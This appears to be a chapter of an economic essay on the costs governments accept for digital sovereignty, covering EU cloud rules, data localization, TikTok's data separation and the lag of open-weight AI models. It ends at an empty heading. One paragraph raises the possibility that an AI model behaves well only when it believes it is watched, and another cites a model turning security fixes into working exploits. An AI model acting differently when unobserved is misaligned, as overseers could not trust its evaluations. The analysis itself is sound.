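A company from outside the EU could reach level 3 if the Commission recognised its home country as safe. That country would need adequate data protection and an open cloud market, and it could not have the power to make a provider disrupt its service. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said American companies would find level 3 very difficult to reach because of the Cloud Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

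Levels 3 and 4 also rely on an EU security certificate for cloud services that doesn't exist yet, though the EU's cybersecurity agency has been working on it since 2019. cep's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* blames the delay partly on attempts to put contested political choices, such as immunity from foreign law, into a technical certificate. European governments have found it hard to agree on strict rules even before anyone has had to pay for them.

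Even level 4 would secure control over only part of what public bodies use. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, points out that no cloud certificate or ownership rule would have preserved foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models when the US government ended that access in June, because access depended on control of the models.

### Where the "tenth of uses" comes from

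The Commission's staff estimate that the strictest requirements, levels 3 and 4, would apply to about 10% of public-sector uses. They based this figure mainly on discussions with three public authorities, which together represent about 200 contracting bodies. The staff expect the rules to matter most to about 6,400 public bodies, so the discussions covered roughly 3% of them.

The staff then compared the result with SecNumCloud, a French security qualification for cloud providers and the closest existing scheme. Its designers assumed that 10% of public-sector uses would need more protection than SecNumCloud offers. They meant SecNumCloud to cover a fifth to a quarter of the remaining 90%, or 18% to 22.5% of all uses. The Commission used 20% for level 2, which left 70% for level 1.

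The two sources broadly agree, but neither is a count of real systems. The number could also change with supply, because the Commission wants risk assessments to consider what is on the market, so that governments don't demand services that nobody sells. If European providers improve, officials may decide that more government work is sensitive.

A tenth of uses may also account for more or less than a tenth of spending. The Commission describes a hypothetical public water company whose payroll, billing and stock control are ordinary uses, while its water monitoring, incident response and early warning systems are critical. Moving one monitoring system might cost far more than moving several small office applications, or far less than moving the billing system.

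The Commission estimates that 70% of public-sector systems still run on public bodies' own premises rather than in the cloud. If critical systems were as likely as others to be in the cloud, only about 3% of all systems (10% of the remaining 30%) would be cloud services that need level 3 or 4. The true share may be lower, because officials have probably been slower to move their most sensitive systems to the cloud.

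### What the Commission expects public bodies to pay

The European Commission estimates that the mandatory scheme in its preferred package would cost public authorities €4–18 billion over ten years. The upper end is about €40 for each EU resident. Some news coverage gives a lower range, €820 million to €4.4 billion, which is the estimate for a voluntary version.

Most of the money, €3–15 billion, would pay for moving existing services from one cloud to another. The Commission estimates that moving a small application costs €20,000–50,000, a medium one €200,000 and a large one €500,000. It also describes a heavily used application that costs €2 million a year to run with a large commercial provider and would take two people six months to move. The Commission's other figures imply a rate of roughly €500 per person per day, so the move would cost about €110,000, or 5–6% of the application's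 annual running cost.

Moving every system subject to the rules would cost much more. In one of the Commission's examples, a mid-size town has 200 IT systems and moves the 60 that are subject to the rules, for €4.7–6 million. But 70% of those 60 need only level 1, which American providers can generally meet already, and only six need level 3. At the Commission's unit costs, moving those six would cost roughly half a million euros. The EU-wide total seems to be based on something closer to this narrower programme, since €3–15 billion spread over 6,400 public bodies is about €0.5–2.3 million each.

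Two things could raise the cost. The first is the deadline. According to the impact assessment, none of the measures obliges anyone to move a service, and moves happen anyway when contracts end. The proposed law, however, gives a public body at most 12 months to move once the risk assessment requires it. Suppose contracts last four years and expire at a steady rate. Only a quarter would expire within the 12 months, so a required move would come early for the other three-quarters. As with German 5G equipment, moving early would cost more than moving at the normal time.

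The second is any lasting increase in the price of the service, which the Commission treats separately from the cost of moving.

The Commission weighs these costs against estimated savings of €21–61 billion over the same ten years. Much of the savings would come from public bodies buying cloud services together. It assumes that joint buying will cover 2% of national authorities' cloud and AI purchases at first and 20% after ten years, when it would cut prices by 20–40%. That would save 4–8% of all such spending in the final year. Using more open-source software and sharing idle computers would bring further savings.

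These savings may be real, but they don't make sovereignty free. Public bodies could negotiate together for a discount from Microsoft and share idle computers without any rule about who owns their provider. When estimating what control is worth, we should not count these savings as a side benefit of sovereignty, and the same goes for the savings promised alongside the EU's telecom ban.

Growth in Europe's own cloud industry is a side benefit that does belong in the calculation. The Commission wants European providers to raise their share of the European market from about 15% to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe. The law would also make buyers of innovative cloud services give some credit for European technology, though this credit could not decide who wins a contract. Part of what governments paid under the law would therefore be for building up the industry.

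### Why another study says €115 billion

In October 2026 the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, published a much higher estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, commissioned the study. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026), CCIA's press release, presents the study's central figure as six times the Commission's upper estimate.

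ECIPE modelled three scenarios for 2027 to 2036, costing €35.6 billion, €115 billion and €233 billion. The scenarios differ in how much work needs levels 3 and 4 and in how far the rules extend to private companies (Rudra, 2026, *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe’s Digital Independence*). ECIPE doesn't present any of them as a forecast.

| Cost over ten years, € billion | European Commission | ECIPE, middle scenario |
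|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 4–18 | 33.3 |
| Private companies | not included | about 80 |
| Total | 4–18 | about 115 |
| Share of affected work at levels 3 and 4 | 10% | 20% |

The gap between €115 billion and €18 billion is €97 billion. Private companies account for about €80 billion of that, and nearly all the rest is the difference between the two estimates for public bodies.

The private costs depend on Article 31 of the proposed law, which lets companies in critical sectors such as banking and energy voluntarily assess their own cloud risks. The Commission could later make these assessments compulsory and specify how companies must address the risks, but it would have to justify this by specific circumstances and consult the member states first. These sectors spend about 15 times as much on cloud services as the public sector, so even a modest extension of the rules adds a lot to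 the total. ECIPE's middle scenario assumes that the rules reach a quarter of the sectors' cloud use, which would cost €80 billion. If the cost is proportional, reaching 5% would cost €16 billion.

CCIA's policy manager called these private costs "not hypothetical but inevitable". A set of scenarios cannot support nearly so strong a claim. The Commission might never use the power, or might use it to require something cheaper than a European provider, such as a tested backup. But it did write the power into the law, and its own estimate of €4–18 billion gives legislators no indication of what using it would cost.

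The remaining disagreement, over public bodies, is smaller than it looks. ECIPE assumes that 20% of work needs levels 3 and 4, twice the Commission's 10%. If costs are proportional to that share, using the Commission's figure would reduce ECIPE's €33.3 billion to about €17 billion, which is within the Commission's range. About 69% of ECIPE's total is the cost of moving services and rewriting software. If the same percentage applies to public bodies, these costs would make up about €11–12 billion of the €17 billion, compared with the Commission's €3–15 billion.

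This calculation is rough, because costs may not be proportional and the two models differ in other ways. ECIPE also argues that the Commission has missed much of the cost of rewriting software, though one of the Commission's examples includes rewriting an application to remove its dependence on proprietary tools. Still, the two sides seem to disagree much more about how many services have to move than about the cost of moving each one.

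Higher prices for cloud services make up about 30% of ECIPE's total. Applying that share to public bodies gives around €10 billion over ten years, or €1 billion a year. This is the closest figure in either estimate to a lasting sovereignty premium, but it comes from a model, not actual contracts.

ECIPE estimated the law's cost (*C*) but not the value of control (*V*), which includes security and resilience. Its study therefore can't show that the law costs more than it is worth. ECIPE also expects smaller additional costs in Germany, France, Spain and Italy, because these countries already apply national cloud rules to some government bodies. Their budgets therefore already include some of Europe's sovereignty premium, which a forecast of the new law's costs leaves out.

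### France: a broad rule, then a narrower one

France tried a strict rule before the EU did. In July 2021 the government told its departments to make the cloud their default for new systems. Departments that put sensitive data in a commercial cloud had to choose a provider that held the SecNumCloud qualification, or a European equivalent, and was beyond the reach of foreign law. The definition of sensitive data was broad and could cover personal data about citizens, economic data about French companies and the systems that departments used to manage their own staff.

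In May 2023 the government narrowed the rule. The data now had to be legally secret or necessary for an essential function of the state, and a breach had to be likely to threaten public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. The first version might have covered a staff holiday calendar, for instance, but the narrower one almost certainly would not.

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, reviewed decisions like these in a 2025 report on the sovereignty of the state's civilian information systems. It found that the education ministry had put performance before sovereignty in choosing a system. If the ministry understood the risk, it must have valued control and side benefits together less than the performance it would have lost.

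The court's other main example is the Health Data Hub, a platform set up in 2019 to give researchers access to French health records. Its managers chose Microsoft's cloud, and officials argued that no French provider could offer what it needed. Critics objected that American authorities might access the data, and the French data protection regulator shared the concern. The platform went for years without the full copy of the national health database it was supposed to hold. In 2020 the health minister promised to move the platform to another provider within about two years, but it was still with Microsoft when the court reported.

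The platform's managers avoided the sovereignty premium by choosing Microsoft, and the court concluded that this choice slowed the project down. Suppose a sovereign provider would have meant 30 units of extra expense and lost features, while the delays from choosing Microsoft were equivalent to 40. The sovereign option would then have been better by 10, even for managers who cared nothing about control. A comparison of the two providers' prices and features in 2019 would have left out the delays.

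The same can happen with a safety tax if regulators or customers refuse a product whose developer skipped a precaution. But the developer has to foresee this, and the health platform's managers either didn't foresee it or thought the better technology was worth the risk.

### Schleswig-Holstein: a migration that may have saved money

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which has about 30,000 administrative staff, has gone further than most governments in leaving Microsoft. In 2024 it decided to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, which is free and open-source. By October 2025 it had also moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to open-source alternatives. In December it reported that nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. Many of the others still needed Word or Excel because specialist software depended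 on them.

The state government expected to invest €9 million once, in 2026, and save more than €15 million a year in licence fees. On those figures, the investment would pay for itself in about seven months, so the sovereignty premium would be negative, at least in the budget.

The budget leaves out the staff's time. During the email migration, employees, including some in the courts, complained about outages and delayed messages, and the state's digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, acknowledged mistakes. If an hour of work costs €40, an hour lost by each of 30,000 employees costs €1.2 million. Losing 12 or 13 hours per employee a year, or about a quarter of an hour a week, would cancel out the whole €15 million saving. Nobody has published a measurement of the time lost, and new software often causes more trouble in its first months than later.

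Schleswig-Holstein is a good example of a government choosing control while Microsoft's products were still available. It is much weaker evidence of willingness to pay, because the government expected to save money overall. Its decision is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a safety measure that made its systems 20% more expensive.

An earlier German attempt shows that such decisions can be reversed. Munich's city government spent about a decade moving its computers from Windows to the open-source system Linux, but the council voted in 2017 to go back. Supporters blamed politics and critics blamed poor software, so the reversal doesn't prove that the sacrifice was too large. But to sustain such a policy, a government has to keep accepting the sacrifice through changes of leadership and complaints from staff.

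### Governments keep the strict rules for critical uses

The French government narrowed its rule after less than two years. The Commission's proposed rule is narrow from the start. About 10% of uses would need a provider under European control, and American providers could generally serve 70%. Public bodies could also get an exemption if no suitable service exists, if a recent tender attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would mean buying "at disproportionate cost".

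The last exemption writes a limit on willingness to pay into the law, but the article gives no figure. A hospital might call a 20% premium disproportionate while a defence ministry accepts 100%. If many public bodies used the exemption, the law would cost much less and deliver much less control than forecast. The Commission could overrule a member state that set the required level too low, but the contracting authorities, which would pay the premium, would make the first judgement about cost.

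Europe's exemptions follow a different pattern from China's. Beijing made exceptions for training AI models, where domestic chips performed worst and the sacrifice was therefore largest. The Commission would make exceptions where the danger is smallest. It would let payroll systems stay with American providers, for example, even though moving them is no harder than moving other software of the same size. In the inequality, Chinese exemptions therefore depend mainly on *C* and European ones mainly on *V*.

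This gives a rough ceiling on what governments would pay for control of an ordinary application. If the proposal became law unchanged, they would have declined to pay the €20,000–50,000 it costs to move a small one out of American control, plus any higher bills afterwards, but they would have accepted those costs for a critical system of the same size. The value of control seems to depend heavily on what the system does, so we shouldn't apply the premium paid for a military database to every government computer.

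The ceiling is less reliable because governments may want a narrow scope partly for fear of American retaliation, not only because of cost. The European Parliament notes that the critics who call the proposal discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. A government could value control over its payroll data at €100,000 and still leave it with Microsoft to avoid a trade dispute.

The narrow scope does help separate control from industrial policy. A government that mainly wanted to build up European cloud companies would want them to have the payroll contracts as well as the military ones, since both bring in revenue. Leaving American providers eligible for most of the work gives up much of that revenue. The strict levels are therefore better evidence about control than China's purchases of domestic chips, though the Commission's target of a 30% market share shows that building up industry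 is still one of its aims.

This evidence fits the conditions reading better than the other two. The proposal exempts public bodies where no usable substitute exists, and both France and the Commission reserved the strictest rules for a small part of the state's work. Schleswig-Holstein applied its policy to almost every workstation in its administration, but it expected to save money by doing so.

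There is still some evidence for the affordability reading. Public bodies would pay these costs themselves, and 77% of those that answered the Commission's consultation supported sovereignty criteria for buying cloud services, although their answers didn't commit them to any spending. The Commission has gone further by tendering for €180 million of sovereign cloud services for its own use, and it also used the tender to test whether providers could meet its definitions. We can't work out the premium from the size of the contract without knowing the best American offer the Commission could have accepted.

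## Data localization: did the cost buy control?

Europe's proposed cloud rules depend mostly on who owns and runs a service, whereas data localization concerns only where organizations store or process their data. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, counted nearly 100 localization rules in 40 countries by early 2023, more than half of them introduced since 2015. The mildest rules let a company send data anywhere as long as it keeps a copy at home. More than two-thirds of the rules require local storage and also stop the data from leaving the country.

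Localization makes computing more expensive, but a country can accept that cost and still leave its data within a foreign government's reach.

### Where the extra cost comes from

The server space for a local copy of data is fairly cheap. But payment companies told Del Giovane and colleagues that they also have to protect the copy, which means duplicating their security measures and hiring more staff.

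Cloud companies lose economies of scale as well. Suppose a data centre costs €10 million a year to run, however many customers it has. Serving 1,000 customers from one centre costs €10,000 per customer a year, and splitting them evenly among five national centres raises that to €50,000.

In a large market, foreign companies usually stay and raise prices or offer fewer services. In a small one, they may leave, and customers then have fewer suppliers.

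Localization can also make fraud harder to detect. Banks use software that learns from past payments to spot suspicious ones, and it works better with more data. If a card is used in Lisbon and an hour later in Lagos, the software can flag this only if it has data on both payments. Del Giovane and colleagues cite an estimate by the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry body, that local storage combined with a ban on sharing could cause a 50% loss in fraud modelling. The industry has an interest in a high figure, and the 11 companies that Del Giovane and colleagues interviewed, most of them headquartered in G7 countries, also had reason to dislike localization.

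### What the estimates measure

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) surveyed businesses on how much localization would add to their data management costs, then used the answers in a model of world trade. On average, firms expected a rule requiring a local copy of data to add 16%, and one that also banned transfers to add 55%. Data management made up 11% of these firms' expenses, according to the OECD, so the increases come to about 2% and 6% of total costs.

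The survey is a weak basis for a global estimate. Only 85 firms answered it in full. The OECD acknowledges that three-quarters of them were large, that 25 were in Japan, and that firms handling personal data may have been more likely to respond.

The 55% also depends heavily on one assumption. About 8% of firms said a ban on transfers would stop them from operating in some markets, and the researchers counted each such answer as a 500% cost increase. Those firms therefore contribute about 40 of the 55 percentage points (0.08 × 500). If the researchers had assumed a 100% increase instead, the average would have been about 23%.

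The simulations suggest that world GDP would rise by 0.18% if every country repealed its localization rules, and that low-income countries would gain more than 1%. If every country instead required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and computing services, world GDP would fall by 0.56%, or by 4.63% if the rules covered every sector. The researchers did not identify any gain in trust from localization itself, so these figures estimate its cost (*C*) and are little evidence of what control is worth (*V*).

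Ferracane, Kren and Van Der Marel (2020) studied how data policies affect the productivity of firms in developed countries. An earlier version of their study predicted that lifting data restrictions would raise productivity by about 4.5% on average, according to Ferracane's *The Costs of Data Protectionism*. But local storage rules, local processing rules and outright bans on transfers make up only 37.5% of their index of restrictions. The rest covers measures such as privacy assessments and conditions on transfers. Restrictions on using data at home also had a slightly larger effect than restrictions on moving it abroad. Much of the 4.5% may therefore have nothing to do with localization.

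Prices measure the premium more directly. Ferracane cites a 2015 study by the Leviathan Security Group, which compared local cloud prices with the cheapest secure option anywhere. A customer in Brazil would have paid 54.6% less on average by using servers abroad, so local servers cost about 120% more (1/0.454 ≈ 2.2). But these prices are more than a decade old, and some customers would have paid extra for a nearby server anyway because it responds faster.

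None of this shows how much governments were willing to pay. Companies and their customers bear most of the cost, as telecom operators did when governments banned Huawei. Many governments also adopted localization rules before anyone had published a good estimate of the cost.

The side benefits are also uneven. Ferracane mentions a $1 billion Apple data centre that created only 50 full-time jobs. Hosting companies gain more. Russia's localization law, in force since 2015, brought a surge of business to Russian data centres, including some run by the French company Orange.

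### Why some rules lasted

In April 2018 India's central bank gave payment companies six months to start storing the full details of Indian payments only in India. It wanted unrestricted access to the records to supervise the companies. Foreign card networks objected, but the bank kept the rule. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because they had not complied, and it lifted each ban once it was satisfied that the company had complied.

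The Indian government was much less successful with a general rule. A 2018 draft law would have made companies keep a copy of nearly all personal data in India. Technology companies and the US government objected, and in August 2022 the Indian government withdrew a later version of the bill. The law it passed in 2023 lets companies send personal data to any country the government hasn't restricted. Stricter rules for some sectors, including payments, remain in force.

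India also had more to lose from a broad rule, because its outsourcing firms process other countries' data. In a 2013 survey that Ferracane describes, nearly two-fifths of Indian service exporters said European rules on data transfers had cost them more than $10 million in lost opportunities. If other countries had copied India's draft, those firms could have lost more.

China relaxed its rules in a similar way. Its 2017 cybersecurity law required operators of critical infrastructure to store important data in China, and later rules made many other companies seek approval before sending data abroad. By 2024 foreign investment was falling and foreign businesses were complaining about approval delays. In March of that year, the government exempted many routine transfers, such as those needed to book a flight or manage staff. It also exempted most companies that export non-sensitive personal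 data about fewer than 100,000 people a year, but it kept the strict rules for important data.

These decisions are roughly what the conditions reading predicts. Both governments kept restrictions on a limited set of sensitive data and dropped broader ones when businesses objected. But India's central bank could also be strict because the direct costs fell largely on foreign companies that didn't want to lose a huge market. A small country with the same rule might have driven those companies away.

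Other governments found cheaper ways to get what they wanted. In 2021 Brazil began requiring financial companies to give regulators access to their data, without making them store it in Brazil. Chile had already introduced an exemption from its rule that banks keep a backup data centre in the country. Suppose local storage costs 30, a guarantee of access costs 5, and both give the regulator the same records. Then the extra 25 buys no more access. India's central bank could reply that a foreign company might break its promise of access in a crisis, when the records matter most.

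Local storage can also become a liability in a crisis. Data kept in the country to protect it from foreign courts may still be within range of a foreign army. Ukraine introduced localization rules for cloud computing in 2022 and then revoked them during the war with Russia.

### TikTok's payment in the United States

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, has probably spent more than any other company to show that it keeps data from a foreign government. American officials feared that China could use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users or secretly influence what they saw.

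In August 2022 TikTok made its final offer to the US government, which the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, later described. A new subsidiary would run the sensitive parts of the American business, and its managers would need government approval. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect the app's source code. The government could order a temporary shutdown in certain circumstances. ByteDance would lose access to most personal data but could still receive public posts and some other data.

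TikTok carried out parts of this plan, known as Project Texas, without waiting for the government to agree. In a court brief, TikTok said it had voluntarily spent $2 billion, or about $12 per American user. According to The Daily Upside's *TikTok’s US Data Safeguards Are a $1.5 Billion Money Pit*, The Wall Street Journal had earlier put the spending at $1.5 billion and found gaps in the separation. TechYes reported that former employees told Fortune the project was "largely cosmetic" and that they had still worked closely with ByteDance executives in Beijing.

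American officials rejected the offer. Some data would still have gone to China, and ByteDance executives would still have had influence over the American business. Oracle would have stored the code, but ByteDance employees, some of them in China, would have kept writing it. The officials also doubted they could detect violations, so the agreement would have depended on trusting ByteDance. They admitted they had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though they said their limited ability to monitor the app might explain this.

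In 2024 Congress told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Shortly before the deadline in January 2025, many users moved to another Chinese app, RedNote, which gained more than 700,000 users in two days. Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans* points out that RedNote had none of the separation that TikTok had paid for.

TikTok secured its place in the American market in January 2026, when ByteDance reduced its share of a new American joint venture to just under 20%. Gordon (2026) writes in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the venture otherwise largely follows Project Texas. The venture stores data with Oracle, reviews the code and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and keeps the advertising and e-commerce business.

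The $2 billion did not secure market access by itself, but it probably wasn't wasted, because the venture needed much the same arrangements. Under the 2024 law, a company counts as controlled by a foreign adversary if a Chinese owner holds at least 20%. ByteDance's 19.9% stake satisfies that part of the law, but its influence over the algorithm would probably not be much different at 20.1%. The law also ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with the venture's use of ByteDance's technology.

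### TikTok's payment in Europe

TikTok's European programme, Project Clover, began in 2023. The company said it would spend €12 billion over ten years on European data centres, limits on staff access and outside monitoring. That is about €69 for each of its 175 million European users, or about €7 a year, but TikTok had yet to spend most of the money when regulators reached their decision.

In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), which led the case for the EU, fined TikTok €530 million, €485 million of it for unlawful transfers of data to China and the rest for failing to tell users about them. TikTok had stored the data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could access it remotely. TikTok had not shown that the data was as well protected as it would be in the EU. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million*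 (2025), this was the first such case about remote access rather than storage.

TikTok had also given the inquiry false information. It had said throughout that it did not store European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the regulator that it had discovered in February that some had been stored there, and that it had since deleted the data.

Despite Project Clover, the Commission ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied with the law within six months. TikTok objected that the decision concerned a period before Clover. It also said that it had never received a request for European data from the Chinese authorities (Grahn, 2025, *Our Response to the Irish Data Protection Commission Decision on Data Transfers*). The first objection is fair when applied to the fine, but less convincing against the suspension order, which the Commission made after considering Clover.

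Even with Clover, TikTok therefore hadn't persuaded the regulator that staff in China could safely use European data, though the decision didn't ban the app. We can infer from TikTok's spending in both markets how much it would pay to keep its users, but not how much either government would have paid to protect them.

### Does local storage keep foreign governments out?

A server's location matters most if a foreign government wants to seize the server, but there are several other ways to get at the data.

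| Route to the data | Does local storage close it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers abroad | Yes, if no copies remain abroad | Deleting foreign copies |
| Ordering a foreign parent company to hand data over | No | An owner beyond the reach of that law, or encryption keys the parent doesn't hold |
| Remote access by staff abroad | No | Access limits that outsiders can check |
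| Hidden functions in software written abroad | No | Independent review of each update, or software written at home |
| Hacking | No, and it may make hacking easier | Better security at every site |

Orders under the American Cloud Act can require a provider to hand over data wherever its servers are, so the stricter levels of Europe's proposed cloud law depend on who owns the provider as well as where the data is stored.

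Staff with remote access can also misuse it without any government order. ByteDance confirmed that employees had accessed journalists' data during an internal investigation, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. Moving the servers would not have prevented this if the same employees had kept their passwords.

Each additional data centre gives attackers another target and makes it harder for companies to apply the same security policy everywhere, as *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) points out. Some localization rules also limit the sharing of data about attacks, so a company may be slower to recognise in one country a threat it has already seen in another.

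Local storage gives the home government more power over the data, because its police and regulators can reach the servers. A state may count this as more control, but citizens who fear surveillance by their own government would not.

### Paying for what is easy to show

Visible compliance means doing things a regulator can easily check, such as storing data in a particular building. Effective control means being able to stop foreign governments or companies from using the data. Visible compliance can contribute to effective control, but a company can have a lot of either and little of the other.

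Suppose a leak to a foreign government would cause a loss of 1,000. Moving the servers home reduces the probability of a leak from 20% to 18%, which is worth 20. Ending remote access from abroad reduces it from 20% to 5%, which is worth 150. Each measure costs the company 30. The regulator can confirm with a site visit that the servers have moved, but it cannot confirm that remote access has ended. If the company only wants to keep its licence, it will move the servers, and the country will get protection worth 20 for a cost of 30.

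The Internet Governance Project's *TikTok’s Project Texas* (2023) called the project "security theater", partly because it holds that TikTok poses no threat. American officials thought the threat was real, but they also found the protection inadequate. "Theater" is still too strong for a plan that gave an outside company full access to the source code. On the evidence available, TikTok bought some control and a larger amount of visible compliance.

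AI developers could pay a safety tax in the same way. Outsiders can see when a developer publishes a long safety report, appoints an advisory board or trains its model to refuse obviously dangerous requests, but they can't easily tell whether the model would behave just as well if it believed nobody was watching. If regulators and customers reward only what they can see, developers may spend a lot on safety without making their systems much better aligned. We should subtract the value of looking safe from such spending before treating it as evidence of what a developer would pay for alignment.

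Even so, an imperfect rule can give regulators legal leverage. Ireland's inquiry led TikTok to correct its evidence about the Chinese servers, and it put the company's future transfers at risk. India's central bank stopped card companies from taking new customers until they complied. A rule that makes AI developers publish safety plans might similarly give courts something to enforce, even if writing a plan doesn't make models safer.

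However, neither case shows that localization created the leverage. The Irish regulator enforced a law that lets data leave Europe if it remains well protected, and India's central bank relied on its power over payment companies. Leverage also depends on finding out about violations. The Irish regulator learned about the Chinese servers from TikTok, more than three years after opening its inquiry.

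There is little direct evidence on whether localization achieves its aims. techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures* suggests judging the benefits against each rule's stated objectives, such as better security or access for regulators. If the aim is to keep foreign governments out, auditors could place marked records in a system and ask staff abroad to retrieve them, before and after the company separates its data. They could also disconnect the local service from its foreign parent for a week to see whether it keeps running and can still install security updates. Similar companies that hadn't localized their data would provide a comparison, since security might have improved everywhere.

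The most convincing evidence would be a real foreign order that failed because the parent company had no technical means of obeying it. TikTok's statement that China has never asked for European data is reassuring if true, but it doesn't show whether the company could have refused.

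## Choosing a weaker AI model to keep control of it

A company that stores its data in its own country may still depend on a foreign supplier to run its software. It can avoid this with AI by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then can't see the user's data or switch the model off. But the best models are closed. Their developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet. A user who wants this control therefore has to accept a capability lag, the number of months by which a model trails the best publicly available one.

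In 2026 the Pentagon made a different sacrifice, giving up Anthropic's model Claude partly because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use it. Here the Pentagon's wish for control conflicted with the developer's safety restrictions.

### How far behind are the models that users can control?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model first matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A buyer who insisted on an American open-weight model therefore had to accept 84 more days of lag.

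The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. If a user installs a new model every 120 days, and each is 64 days behind when installed, the user's average lag is 64 + 60 = 124 days, nearly twice the lag at release.

The lag also depends on the task. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general capability in early 2026. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated a longer lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a cyber lag somewhat shorter than that for two earlier models, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests,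 so we can't tell whether the gap widened again.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, general capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Leading open-weight models, general capability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity (Lee and Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
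| Leading open-weight models, cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

Raschka gives no separate figure for European or other national models, but Kimi scored higher than every other open-weight model, so any European open-weight model was at least 93 days behind. The lag is probably much longer for models that countries have trained from scratch, which CNAS judged to be far behind the best. Adapting a foreign model also takes time. If a government started with Ergo on the day of its release and spent six months adapting it, the result would be about a year behind at launch.

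### What a lag costs the user

A user loses the work that the better model would have done, and a number of months is a poor measure of that. One way to convert it is to look at the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a group that estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, and open-weight models trailed by about 4.4 months. Closed models could therefore manage tasks longer by a factor of

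$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74.$$

By the same formula, Kimi's lag in December corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 and Ergo's to about 2.1.

If the best closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, an open-weight model that trails by 4.4 months can complete tasks of about seven hours half the time. The lag therefore overstates the loss for users with short, routine tasks, and an office that uses AI for ten-minute jobs may never notice the difference. But Mozilla is too generous in concluding that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, because a model that fails half the time on seven-hour tasks isn't good enough for anyone who needs reliable work.

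A lower price can also make up for part of the lag. In September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on an Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. A user with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model 1.67 times as often and keep the best answers, which is Leike's way of recovering lost performance.

For other users, the number of months understates the loss. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months when the questions were public but 8–10 months when they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A company's own work is more like the private tests. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, also points out that the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks.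 A research laboratory may get most of its benefit from the few tasks that only the newest model can do.

The loss from using a weaker model is greater for those who face an opponent, such as cybersecurity defenders, than for a payroll department. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who relies on a lagging model like this one has to worry about what attackers could do with a model six months newer.

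Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Nobody could have bought those models, so they don't add to a customer's sacrifice, but they matter to a government worried about what a rival state's laboratories can do.

### Who accepts the lag?

Governments that fund national models spend money on them but do not necessarily accept weaker AI. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The computing cost money, but the model's weaker performance is a sacrifice only when someone uses it for work that a better model could have done. CNAS's count of government-backed projects shows how widespread the spending is, but not how many officials use the models.

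Some national and local models involve no loss of capability. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Commercial developers have little reason to serve such a small market. If nobody sells a better Māori model, the broadcaster has gained control without giving up performance.

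The clearest evidence would come from an office where civil servants can use both a national model and a leading closed one without paying for either. If managers told them to use the national model for sensitive files and they finished less work as a result, the government would in practice have accepted the national model's weaker performance.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines can keep client files, medical records or source code away from an AI supplier. They also pay lower fees, and some would have switched for that reason alone. A hospital gives much stronger evidence that it values confidentiality if it spends more on its own hardware than a closed model would have cost and gets worse answers.

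Usage figures for open-weight models can be misleading for the same reason. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will gain ground in repetitive automation, as measured by their share of the API market. A company that uses Kimi through an API still sends its data to somebody else's computers. It can change hosts easily, which gives it some control, but it has not sacrificed anything for confidentiality.

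### Why the Pentagon gave up Claude

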